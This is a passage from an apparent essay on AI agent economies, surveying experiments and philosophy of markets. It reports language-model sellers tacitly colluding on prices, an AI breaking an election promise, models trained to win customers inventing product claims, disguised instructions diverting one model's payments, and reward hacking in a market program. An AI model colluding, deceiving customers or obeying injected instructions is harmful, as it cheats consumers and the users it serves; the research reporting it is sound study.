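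This is a fair criticism of how smooth the decline looks. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the decline and stop it, and answer that economic power can be used to weaken political and cultural resistance. That is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Its chances depend largely on when it begins. A general strike would be a powerful threat in an economy that gets 60 per cent of its income from labour, but would barely interrupt production once AI had taken over nearly all the work. Jedlička's point about expectations is therefore especially important, because people who act on a forecast of the decline may still have the power to prevent it.

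### Wolves and dogs

All these arguments assume that competition will favour AI that is bad for people, or at least indifferent to them. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks defends this assumption, arguing that competitive pressure on companies and armies will select for AI systems that deceive others and gain power. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that whether selection produces selfishness depends on who or what is doing the selecting.

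Boudry and Friederich think that AI development is more like the breeding of dogs than the evolution of wolves. Wolves have to find food and defend themselves, but for thousands of years people decided which dogs would breed, and they often preferred those that were friendly and obedient. Buyers likewise want AI that is obedient and doesn't attack them, so even ruthless competition between AI companies may favour these traits. However, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went "feral", reproducing without human supervision, natural selection could make them very dangerous.

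In this account, buyers and developers have goals, and docile AI results from their choices. The market needs no goal of its own. But buyers get only the traits they select for, and these may not be good for anyone in the long run. For example, breeders have produced dogs that struggle to breathe because people liked their flat faces.

People choose which of Ely and Szentes's machines to buy and run, as breeders choose animals, but the machines copy themselves, and buyers overlook small differences that affect how fast they multiply. A dog breeder would have the same problem if she could not quite tell her dogs apart and let them mate freely. Boudry and Friederich's comparison is therefore more reassuring as long as companies decide which AI systems to copy as well as which to buy.

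It also assumes that the buyers are people. In an agent economy, a firm's purchasing agent might choose the software that other agents run on, and perhaps its own replacement. It would select whatever did best by its own criteria, which would include docility towards people only if somebody had added that criterion and kept checking that it was still there.

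## What markets of AI agents have produced in models and experiments

An agent that misjudges what its household wants may buy the wrong things at the going prices. Hadfield and Koh treat this harm as separate from the price distortion that can result when agents share the same mistakes.

Agents' mistakes move prices more when they all err in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 households buy eggs through agents. At a price of £p a tray, each household wants 10 − p trays a month, and farmers supply p trays per household. Supply equals demand at £5, and every household gets five trays. Now suppose each agent, independently and at random, buys two trays more or two trays fewer than its household wants. The average error is typically about 0.06 of a tray, which moves the price by about 3 pence. If all the agents buy two trays too many, perhaps because they learned from the same cookery sites,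 the price rises to £6.

| Agents' mistakes | Price | Trays per household | Gain to each household | Farmers' gain per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £5 | 5 | £12.50 | £12.50 |
| Two too many or too few, at random | about £5 | 7 or 3 | £10.50 | £12.50 |
| All two too many | £6 | 6 | £6.00 | £18.00 |
| All two too few | £4 | 4 | £16.00 | £8.00 |

Random mistakes leave the price correct but waste the most in total, because half the households have eggs that the other half would value more. So a correct price doesn't show that agents are serving their owners well. Shared mistakes waste less here, but they move a good deal of money between households and farmers.

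In the last row, the households do better than they would with perfect agents because low demand lowers the price of eggs. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which buying agents' mistakes can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off. But any one household would gain another £2 by correcting its agent and buying six trays at £4. If every household did this, the price would return to £5.

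An agent that follows its instructions perfectly can also do harm. Suppose a household values a tray at £9 and a farmer can supply it for £2. Each might get a better price with an agent that refuses some offers its owner would accept. But if the household's agent refuses any price above £3 and the farmer's refuses any price below £8, they don't trade and lose £7 of surplus. Hadfield and Koh think this could become a race to the bottom, since owners can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's.

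### Programs that learned to charge more

Most of the experiments on sellers build on a simulation that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. In it, two sellers repeatedly set prices, whereas the owners of the mineral springs set quantities. The sellers' goods differed slightly, so a seller who charged a little more than the other lost only some customers. Each seller used *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps estimates of how profitable each price is, usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price, defined here as the Nash equilibrium price of a single round.

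If the good costs £1 to supply, the competitive price in this market is about £1.47, and a monopolist who owned both sellers would charge about £1.93. High prices are hard to sustain because, when both sellers charge £1.93, one who cuts her price to £1.60 raises her profit by about a fifth and halves her rival's. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), Calvano's programs learned to punish such cuts and then return to the high price. Economists expect *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement, to work this way.

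Others suspect that prices stay high because the programs stopped trying alternatives. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who found that prices moved towards the competitive level when they forced the programs to explore more. A program might try a low price in a round when its rival happens to do the same. Both earn little, so the program records low prices as unprofitable and rarely tries them again. Winston Dou and colleagues found a similar trap among trading programs, which learned from random noise that aggressive trading was unprofitable. Lee adds that, according to John Asker and colleagues, the outcome depends heavily on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices.

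Whether the high price could be a goal depends on which explanation is correct. Programs that punish a price cut and then go back to £1.93 restore the outcome after a disturbance, as a thermostat does. Programs in a learning trap do not correct disturbances, and would have stayed at any other price where they had stopped experimenting. Even punishment would not give the market a goal of its own, because each program punishes to protect its own future profit.

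Simple pricing software has been studied in real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had merely predicted demand better, a single adopter should have gained something too. The finding therefore suggests that the programs interacted, though margins alone can't show whether they were punishing each other or had stopped exploring.

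### Two copies of GPT-4

Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and a clever competitor can exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would use them to set prices. Language models can set prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for both sellers in Calvano's market, in runs of 300 rounds. In each round, each agent received the prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 earlier rounds, together with notes it had written to itself. The agents were not told the demand function or that their rival was a computer.

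Fish and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation, retaliation or avoiding price wars. They used two versions of the instructions: one added that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability, and the other encouraged risky experiments and said that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times and averaged the last 50 rounds.

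Prices and profits were above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. Prices were much higher under the first version, which warned against unprofitable actions. They sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. The wording therefore explains part of the result, since an agent given that warning may reasonably hesitate to cut its price. It can't easily explain all of it, because prices stayed above the competitive level even when the instructions mentioned the advantage of undercutting.

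Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. It chose a substantially higher price, while sentences about undercutting led to lower prices. This is better evidence than asking an agent for its reasons, because it shows that changing the text changes the price. But only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mention price wars, so explicit worry about them probably explains only part of the agents' pricing.

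The agents also behaved as if they were rewarding and punishing each other. When one lowered its price, the other tended to follow, and the effect faded over several rounds. This response was stronger under the first version of the instructions. The main results, including the high prices, first appeared with two identical copies of GPT-4, and they held with random noise, unequal demand, different kinds of pricing agent and a much newer model, GPT-5.2. Fish and colleagues found similar results in auctions where the highest bidder pays its own bid.

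### Four sellers and four models

Lee tested the effect of the choice of model more systematically in a four-seller version of the same market. He used the cheapest models from four providers (Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek), with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. He again instructed them only to pursue long-run profit. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. With four sellers and a cost of £1, the competitive price is £1.33 and the monopoly price is £2.05. Lee's index of collusion is 0 when the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit.

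| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | £1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | £2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | £1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | £2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | £2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| One of each | £1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The same instructions in the same market produced near-monopoly profits with one model and no more than competitive profits with another. In the GPT markets, prices usually drifted to about £3, which was more than a monopolist would have charged and high enough that many customers stopped buying. The sellers earned slightly less on average than they would have by competing. According to Lee, the agents' plans contained only a rule to stay close to the other prices, with no calculation of profit, so prices followed whichever seller had changed its price last.

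Lee's data also bear on the dispute about exploration, because they include what looks like a failure to explore. Every Gemini seller opened at £3.00 in every run, and four of the 20 all-Gemini runs settled at that price, with each seller earning less than half the competitive profit. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to £2.00 would have earned about 14 times as much. Yet the sellers stayed at £3.00 and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave.

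Punishment was weak even where the high price was profitable. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers cut their own price in response to a new undercut only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 per cent. High prices lasted partly because sellers rarely undercut them. Fish and colleagues found a clearer pattern of reward and punishment, but they used two sellers instead of four, a different model and a longer record of past rounds. Both explanations of algorithmic collusion may be correct, but for different agents.

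On average, mixing models made no clear difference to prices, though it should have lowered them if the high prices depended on sellers sharing the same model. The index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Some mixtures seemed to raise the index and others to lower it, but none of these differences is statistically significant on Lee's main test once he corrects for having tested seven mixtures. That includes the low figure for the market with one seller of each kind. A firmer finding is that no market with GPT in it settled more than five times out of 20.

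In the mixed markets, the sellers that did least to raise prices earned the most. Gemini set the highest opening and final prices, and its competitors priced slightly below it and took more of the customers. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. An owner who chose Gemini would have helped keep prices high mainly for her competitors' benefit, almost certainly without intending to.

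Language models have also restricted competition by dividing a market between them. In an experiment by Ryan Lin and colleagues, which Lee describes, two firms chose how much of two goods to produce. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the good that its rival could make more cheaply. Some of this specialisation is useful because it lowers production costs, but it also leaves each good with a single seller. *Institutional AI* (2026) built on this experiment. Lee reports that pairs of firms running different models colluded about as much as pairs running the same one. Forbidding collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but enforcing the ban from outside did.

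### Ordering from the first restaurant that answers

Agents can make more kinds of mistakes in a marketplace where they also search and negotiate. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with a certain dish and outdoor seating. It searches a list, questions the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one. If the order lacks anything the customer needed, it is worth nothing to her. Otherwise it is worth twice the average price of the dishes, and her gain is that value minus what she pays.

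Bansal and colleagues compared the customers' total gain with what four hypothetical rules for choosing a restaurant would produce. The first two rules consider every restaurant that serves the right dishes, ignoring other needs such as outdoor seating, and pick either one at random or the cheapest. The other two consider only restaurants that meet all the customer's needs, and again pick either one at random or the cheapest. Picking the cheapest of these gives the best possible result. With an ordinary search function, the leading commercial models beat the first two rules. When the search returned the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

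That success is unsurprising, because each agent was instructed to find everything the customer needed at the lowest price. The failures are more interesting because they went against those instructions. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever accepting the third. Some agents paid as soon as an offer arrived, without waiting to compare it with others.

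Suppose one restaurant answers in a second and charges £12 for a meal, and another takes five seconds and charges £9 for the same meal. If every agent accepts the first offer, the slower restaurant can lower its price as far as it likes and still sell nothing. It would do better to spend the money on a faster computer. Hadfield and Koh describe this kind of price distortion, which is caused by a habit the agents share. If each agent picked a restaurant at random instead, half of the customers would still overpay, but the cheaper restaurant would get the other half of the orders.

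Magentic Marketplace has no mechanism like the auction that selected among Gode and Sunder's random traders, so an agent's bad choice directly affects its owner. When searches in the restaurant market returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

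Fake awards, invented reviews and text disguised as system instructions misled some models much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while disguised instructions could divert all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. However, every model that Bansal and colleagues tested preferred early offers.

Sellers may learn to use such habits. *Institutional AI* describes a 2026 study by Affonso of what he calls "vertical tacit collusion". In this kind of collusion, a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shopping agents, and neither needs to know what the other is doing. For instance, a platform might learn to show certain offers first while a seller learns to make those offers expensive.

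### Winning customers by exaggerating

In the experiments so far, the agents could change their prices but not their dispositions. Competition may also affect how companies train agents. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products from Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two pitches for the same product and said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning pitches. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

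El and Zou summarise the sales results as a 6.3 per cent gain in sales and a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. With the first method, the trained model's share of wins against the untrained model rose from 50 to 56.3 per cent, and misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. With the second, the share rose to 55.9 per cent and misrepresentation rose by 14 per cent.

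These percentages also make the change look larger than it was. Before training, a checking program flagged 2.28 per cent of Llama's pitches as misleading. After the second method it flagged 2.60 per cent, or about three more pitches in every thousand. Repeated checks of the untrained model gave figures from 1.76 to 2.54 per cent, so the difference is hard to distinguish from noise. Qwen's misleading pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent under the first method, a relative increase of 57 per cent, though Qwen won almost no additional customers.

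El and Zou's results with a second audience, customers described only by traits such as age and income, strengthen the finding. Misrepresentation rose again for both models and both methods, with the largest increase from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent. Results for other kinds of bad behaviour were less consistent. El and Zou also trained models to write election messages and social media posts. With the first audience, disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts but fell in Llama's. With the second audience, disinformation in election messages did not rise on average.

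El and Zou did not instruct the models to deceive, and they report that deception increased even when they explicitly told the models to be truthful. In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. An invented detail can win a comparison if the customer can't check it, and the training then makes such details more common. This is the kind of filter Nozick described, here selecting among habits of writing. It can work without any seller wanting to deceive, as long as customers reward pitches they can't verify.

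El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over from simulated customers to people. But the participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They never received the product, so they couldn't return it or warn their friends if the pitch had misdescribed it. El and Zou accept that real customers might punish invented claims, which would weaken the effect.

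### Loans and broken promises

All these agents had been told that they were buying or selling. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tested whether economic behaviour would appear without that instruction. Six agents, running either GPT or DeepSeek models, were placed in a small simulated world for up to 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day to stay active and a little more for every call to its model, and dropped out when it had none left. It could earn energy by solving computer security puzzles, of which there were three a day. Agents could also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy. Their instructions did not suggest any economic strategy.

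In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents made 86 transfers of energy. Thirty-four went to agents that would otherwise have lacked the energy for the next day's charge, and 30 of these recipients were still active the day after. Zhang and Shang found 18 loans, counting a transfer as a loan only if the agents had described it as a debt and energy came back within a day. In some worlds an elected leader assigned the puzzles, and a few candidates promised puzzles to agents in exchange for votes. One candidate won, gave the puzzles to others, and later admitted breaking the promise.

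Zhang and Shang compare these worlds with one that had no puzzles to solve, and so no production. Its agents exchanged messages and held elections but made no transfers. Zhang and Shang conclude that resources, communication and a way to transfer things were not enough for transfers to occur in that world. This is weak evidence about production in general, because there was only one such world and its agents all dropped out with energy left, when they ran out of permitted calls to their models. They may have given each other no energy because none of them needed it.

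Changing the rules had clearer effects. When energy no longer affected whether an agent stayed active, there was only 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. Agents still competed for puzzles, making 36 promises of access in four worlds. With both kinds of model, letting the elected leader control the puzzles, instead of having the system hand them out at random, increased inequality between agents. By contrast, removing the sentence that told agents to survive made little difference to how often they helped each other.

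So the agents were not just following a line in their instructions. But they had tools for sending energy and voting, and they had been trained on a vast amount of human writing about loans, elections and broken promises. A person who finds a chessboard and pieces in an otherwise empty room may start a game without instructions, and we wouldn't conclude that they had invented chess. The experiment shows which familiar kinds of economic behaviour these agents take up under particular rules. Testing whether agents could invent such behaviour would require agents that had never read about it.

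The agents' help for one another also did not produce an economy that sustained them. In the 12 main worlds, the agents earned 944 units of energy but used roughly four times as much staying active and calling their models. They lived mostly on their starting energy and lasted about 11 days on average. In the four worlds without the instruction to survive, all the agents eventually dropped out.

### The same goal or the same habits

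Agents can produce a common result without having a common objective. Four sellers who each want profit have the same kind of goal but don't share one, just as two children who each want the last slice of cake don't. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction for agent societies, whose members may have identical objectives as long as each would pursue its own even when this conflicts with the others'. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers profited from prices that Gemini helped to keep high. A team that shared the goal of high total profit would have had no reason to undercut its own members.

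Shared training is a better explanation of the preference for first offers. Accepting the first offer doesn't serve the customers, and it serves only the businesses that respond quickly. Bansal and colleagues found this weakness in models from several companies, so it may come from something common to how language models work or are trained, but their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

Hadfield and Koh describe how a company that sells pricing agents to competing shops might design them to keep prices high when they meet each other, because shops would pay more for such agents. The shops would not have to agree on anything, or even know about the design. High prices would then be a real objective, set by the software company, and one could look for evidence of it in the company's documents as well as in its agents' behaviour.

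To show that agents shared a goal nobody had given them, an experimenter would first have to rule out a common habit or a hint in the prompt by replacing some agents with differently trained ones and rewording the instructions. She would then have to offer one agent a private gain from spoiling the common result. If the agents still maintained that result at their own expense, their individual objectives could not easily explain it. None of these experiments found anything like this. The closest finding is that sellers punish price cuts. A seller may lose money today by doing so, but if it expects to earn the money back later, it has its own reason to punish.

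### What a few hundred rounds can't show

Lee and colleagues argue that two or three agents haggling over a price are too few for complex market behaviour to appear. Most of these experiments have only a few agents. The largest, Magentic Marketplace, was static, because neither the agents nor the market changed in response to earlier trades. A business could not build a reputation, and a customer's agent that overpaid for one meal could not be more careful with the next.

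More sellers would probably make tacit collusion harder. Economic theory predicts this, and Lee notes that experiments with human subjects confirm it. The pricing experiments also keep the same sellers throughout, but in a real town where cafés charge monopoly prices, a new café may open, just as the fifth farmer entered the egg market. Each seller in the experiments offers only one product, whereas in Scarf's economy the trouble arose because changing one price unsettled the markets for other goods.

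Runs as short as Lee's, which lasted 200 rounds, would also miss slow changes. In Ely and Szentes's model, altered machines that started at one in a million with a 1 per cent advantage would still be fewer than three in a million after 200 rounds, so an experimenter who stopped then would report that the market was working normally.

Size doesn't cure every problem, however. Return to the households whose agents each buy two trays of eggs too many or too few. If N agents make errors of typical size s, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of r, the typical size of the average error is

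s × √(r + (1 − r)/N).

When the agents' errors are independent (r = 0), the typical error in the price falls from about 3p with 1,000 agents to 0.1p with a million. But if r is 0.1, a fairly weak correlation, the price is typically off by about 32p with either number of agents. Agents that run on a handful of models could easily have errors this correlated, and adding more copies of them would not make the price more accurate.

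## Who sets the objective of an agent economy and who answers for its results

The sellers in the pricing experiments had instructions about their own profits but not about the market as a whole. The people who write a market's rules often have aims for the whole market, as the town council did when it licensed the egg stalls. The philosopher Joseph Heath bases a theory of business ethics on such an aim. According to the Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *Book Reviews*, he begins by asking what markets are for.

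Heath's answer is Pareto efficiency. Ordinary morality usually forbids taking away a neighbour's living to earn a little more. A farmer who undercuts her neighbour may do that, but Heath thinks capitalism is right to let her. He describes markets as "staged competition". As in a football match, the players are allowed to try to beat each other because the contest benefits other people, here by getting goods, at the lowest cost, to those who will pay most for them.

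The permission to seek profit has limits. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* reports Heath's argument that self-interest alone can't make a market efficient, so traders also need regulation and self-restraint. A farmer may charge less than her neighbour, but she shouldn't sell stale eggs as fresh or let her hens foul a stream, even if the law doesn't stop her, because profiting this way defeats the purpose of letting her compete.

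Heath treats efficiency as a purpose that society assigns to markets. His argument requires only that society has good reason to keep markets for the sake of efficiency and can hold traders to that purpose, even if the market itself aims at nothing.

The main objection is that efficiency permits too much. Endörfer and Larue argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath's approach fails to rule out significant harms even under perfect competition. In the egg market, the price fell to about £4.50 a tray when a fifth farmer joined with a cost of £3. If a sixth joins with the same cost, the price falls to about £3.50, and the farmer whose cost is £4 sells nothing. Total surplus rises from £12 to £13, but she may lose her farm if eggs were her only income. Nobody has lied or polluted, so nobody has done wrong under Heath's approach. A defender could answer that helping her is the government's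 job. That may be the best policy, but the government would need some purpose besides efficiency, because the result in which she loses her farm is already efficient.

### Paying a market to fetch a cup

Someone who builds a market inside a computer can decide where all the money comes from, as the computer scientist Eric Baum did in the 1990s with a program he named Hayek. A town has no such control over its farmers and can only hope that they will serve its purpose.

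*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces market-based architectures to John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid for the right to post messages. Jürgen Schmidhuber let the rules choose their own bids and required that trading neither create nor destroy credit, and Baum added strict property rights. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a later version of Baum's program. Each agent has a rule, some wealth, a bid and only one possible action, so a complex task takes several agents.

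Suppose engineers want a robot to put a cup on a table, and pay £10 whenever it does. The cup is in a closed cupboard. The engineers auction the first turn, and an agent that can only open cupboards wins it with a bid of £8. It opens the cupboard and then owns the next turn, which it auctions. An agent that can only fetch cups buys that turn for £9, puts the cup on the table and collects the £10.

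| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opener | £8 to the engineers | £9 from the fetcher | £1 |
| Fetcher | £9 to the opener | £10 from the engineers | £1 |

The opener makes money because an open cupboard is worth more to the fetcher than a closed one, even though the opener never receives the reward directly. If the cupboard had been empty, the fetcher would not have bid, and the opener would have lost £8.

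Over many rounds, these gains and losses change which agents exist. In the later version, an agent with more than 1,000 units of wealth can create a child and give it some money in return for a share of the child's profits. Agents pay a small tax on the computing time they use. Earlier versions charged a fixed tax and removed any agent that ran out of money. Property rights matter because of this selection. If the program also paid £9 to another agent that merely happened to be active when the cupboard opened, that agent would grow rich and multiply without having helped.

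Agents may still bid less than a turn is worth to them. If the first turn is worth £9 to the opener, it might bid £5 to save money and lose the turn to an agent with a worse plan that bids £6. Chang and colleagues, in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), use a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it does best to bid exactly what the turn is worth to it.

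The engineers also give each agent a copy to compete with. Both fetchers will bid £10 for the second turn, so the winner pays the opener £10. Both openers will therefore bid £10 for the first turn. Another agent, whose plan leads to a chipped cup for which the engineers pay only £4, bids £4 and loses. The agents care only about their own money, but there is a Nash equilibrium in which their trades select the best plan for the whole task. This assumes that the agents know what each turn is worth. In practice they have to learn it by trading, and they may not reach this equilibrium.

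The engineers set this market's objective through their rule for paying out £10. No agent needs to represent a cup on a table, and the agent that opens cupboards would do so for any buyer. Yet this market comes closer to having a goal than the egg market did, because every agent's income ultimately depends on the cup. In the egg market, no trader's income depended on clean water, so the trades stayed the same when a farmer's hens fouled the stream. Here, if someone moves the cup to a drawer, agents that open cupboards lose money, and an agent that opens drawers can take over if one exists or arises. If the engineers began to pay for broken cups instead, the same process could produce a market whose agents break cups.

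The engineers can lose control of the objective by paying for the wrong thing. If a camera checks for the outline of a cup, an agent that puts down a photograph of one also earns £10, a failure that AI researchers call *reward hacking*. The engineers can also lose control if someone outbids them, such as an advertiser who pays £12 to have the robot wave a sign.

The agents may also collude. Suppose one fetcher stays out of the auction, so that the other pays only the next-best bid, say £3. Opening the cupboard is then worth only £3 to an opener, so the agent that chips the cup wins the first turn with its bid of £4. The engineers still pay £10 for an undamaged cup, but the price paid to the opener no longer reflects this.

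### Origins, boundaries and budgets

Researchers still draw on Baum's work. *Economy of Minds* (2026), for example, uses it to study economic interaction between AI agents. But an economy of agents that buy things for people will have many more sources of money than his program. In their proposals for such economies, Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by how they begin and how open they are to the human economy. An agent economy can be intentional, if someone builds it for a purpose, or emergent, if it grows as people adopt agents. Its boundary can be permeable, so that trade and problems pass through easily, or impermeable.

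Baum's program was intentional and almost sealed. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, by default, AI agents will join the existing economy without a plan or a sealed boundary. They worry about events like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. A boundary might contain such a crash, but agents behind a completely sealed one couldn't buy anything for people outside it. One compromise is a separate currency for agents, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under certain rules. No single firm can maintain this boundary, because it depends on what every other firm allows its agents to do.

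The boundary also affects whose objective the economy serves. The engineers controlled the robot with their £10 because the agents had no other income. If anyone can bring in money, the agents will serve whoever brings the most.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed judging an auction by an *envy test*. An auction passes if nobody afterwards prefers someone else's purchases and unspent money to their own. Suppose Mara and Joel each have 100 credits, and their agents bid for ten hours of computing and ten hours with a laboratory robot. Mara values an hour of computing three times as much as an hour with the robot, and Joel's preferences are the reverse. If both cost 10 credits an hour, Mara buys all the computing and Joel buys all the robot's time, and neither envies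 the other.

If Joel had 900 credits, computing would cost 25 credits an hour and the robot 75. Mara could afford four hours of computing. Joel would have the other six and all the robot's time, and Mara would much prefer his share to her own.

This proposal makes the bidding fair, and it can also set the market's objective. When people have suitable tastes, as in the cake example, their budgets determine how much each of them counts in what the market maximises. By choosing equal budgets, the designers give everyone the same weight before trading begins, so the market has an objective that somebody chose for a reason.

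But equal budgets are hard to enforce. Joel could get his 900 credits by registering eight imaginary people. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways to prove that each account belongs to a different person, such as iris scans or the testimony of people already verified. They also concede that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly with the same credits, and that people without agents would need another way to have their preferences counted.

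### Can a market have a mission?

The more ambitious proposal is a *mission economy*, in which designers would direct agent markets towards a collective goal, such as slowing climate change or preventing pandemics, and agents would earn currency for progress towards it. Tomašev and colleagues want credit for a result to flow back to every agent that contributed to it, much as the fetcher's payment reached the opener.

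They report several criticisms of earlier government-led missions. A mission may reduce a complicated problem to a simple target, favour particular industries, or damage something else people care about, as when an environmental policy holds back a poor country's growth. They advise settling the mission through a democratic process and then rewarding outcomes without prescribing the means. Measuring outcomes well then becomes very important, because agents on a mission could profit from whatever the measurements miss, much as Ely and Szentes's machines multiplied by deviating too little for buyers to detect.

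Hayek would have had a more basic objection, based on his distinction between a catallaxy and an organisation. If everyone in a market works towards one goal, the market has become an organisation, even if its members pay each other. Lister (2011), in *The 'Mirage' of Social Justice*, explains that Hayek didn't mind if legislators deliberately wrote all the rules of a spontaneous order, as long as the rules were general and served no common purpose beyond making people treat each other justly, chiefly by respecting each other's persons and property. A mission economy deliberately breaks this condition by directing its members towards a shared goal.

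The objection is right about Baum's program, which is an organisation that uses prices internally and whose agents have no other ends that anyone needs to protect. It is less convincing if whoever sets the mission is only one customer among many. Suppose a government pays £50 for each tonne of plastic that agents remove from the sea. Some agents will build nets and others will buy up old fishing gear, using local knowledge that the government lacks. Their owners can also ignore the offer and use the agents for something else. Most of what Hayek valued in markets survives, because people can still pursue their own ends.

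But this trade doesn't show whether the mission is worth the money. If a tonne of plastic does only £20 of damage, agents will still collect it for £50, and a thriving business will grow around the wasteful spending. The officials who set the £50 payment have less reason to stop overpaying than a household buying eggs, because they are spending other people's money. So a mission economy needs outside checks on whether the mission is worthwhile, through elections or independent audits, and needs them more as the mission's share of the economy grows.

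### A result nobody willed

If designers give a market an objective, they are to blame for that objective, but it is harder to know whom to blame for a result that no designer, trader or agent wanted. Hayek argued in *The Mirage of Social Justice*, the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, that nobody is to blame for such a result and that it can't be unjust.

According to Lister, Hayek begins with the claim that "only human conduct can be called just or unjust". We can call a state of affairs unjust only if we hold someone responsible for bringing it about or allowing it. In a market, one person's wealth and another's poverty result from countless separate decisions, and nobody intended or foresaw this outcome. Hayek concludes that the difference between them is neither just nor unjust. The Centre for Independent Studies (2015) gives a contrasting case from Homer, in which Achilles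 could complain of injustice because Agamemnon himself had divided the spoils of war and kept the best prize.

Hayek thought that people who complain about the market wrongly imagine that someone is in charge of it. In a passage that *Hayek on Social Justice* reprints, he writes that people interpreted the market's results "as if some thinking being deliberately directed them". This is a good criticism of anyone who treats the market as a group agent and then blames it.

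But the absence of an intention doesn't by itself show that nobody is responsible. Hayek himself began by allowing that a state of affairs can be unjust if someone is responsible for letting it come about. Lister points out that if somebody had a duty to relieve a person's poverty, the poverty could be unjust even though nobody caused it on purpose. Similarly, we may call a government unjust if it could easily have rescued the victims of a flood and chose not to, even though we don't call the flood itself unjust.

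The political philosopher Raymond Plant, whose *Modern Political Thought* (1991) Lister cites, argued that people can be answerable for results they foresee, even if they don't intend them. We can often foresee the pattern of market results even if, as Hayek could rightly say, nobody can foresee how a particular person will do. A council that doubles the speed limit outside a school can know that more children will be hurt without knowing which ones, and it could hardly excuse itself by saying that it meant no harm. Similarly, anyone can predict that the poorest households in an egg market will be the likeliest to go without eggs, although nobody who sets up the market knows which households will be poor in ten years' time.

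Some of Hayek's admirers accept that he has to answer this. *Is Social Justice a Mirage?* (2023) says that a thorough critique of social justice must deal with rules that predictably favour some groups over others. Hayek also agreed with Rawls that principles of justice apply to the rules of institutions. Lister adds that legislators can change those rules without abolishing the market, for example by protecting tenants or banning cartels.

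Someone can be answerable for a result without having done wrong. The council might show that the faster road saves more lives by getting ambulances to hospital, and defenders of markets might show that every alternative leaves the poor worse off. Lister thinks Hayek's real argument is of this kind. Hayek believed that a government could achieve social justice only by taking so much control that it destroyed a free society. That is a claim about what happens when governments intervene, so we have to test it case by case rather than derive it from the meaning of the word "unjust".

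### The powers that a market creates

Waheed Hussain goes further in *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023). He argues that markets are systems of governance, like states, and need a similar justification. When a wage falls, workers move to other jobs, whatever they think of the pattern of production they are joining. Hussain says this mechanism bypasses their judgement. He thinks a society can justify it only if it responds to every value that matters, including fairness and the environment as well as efficiency, and if people can see the justification and have good reason to trust the system.

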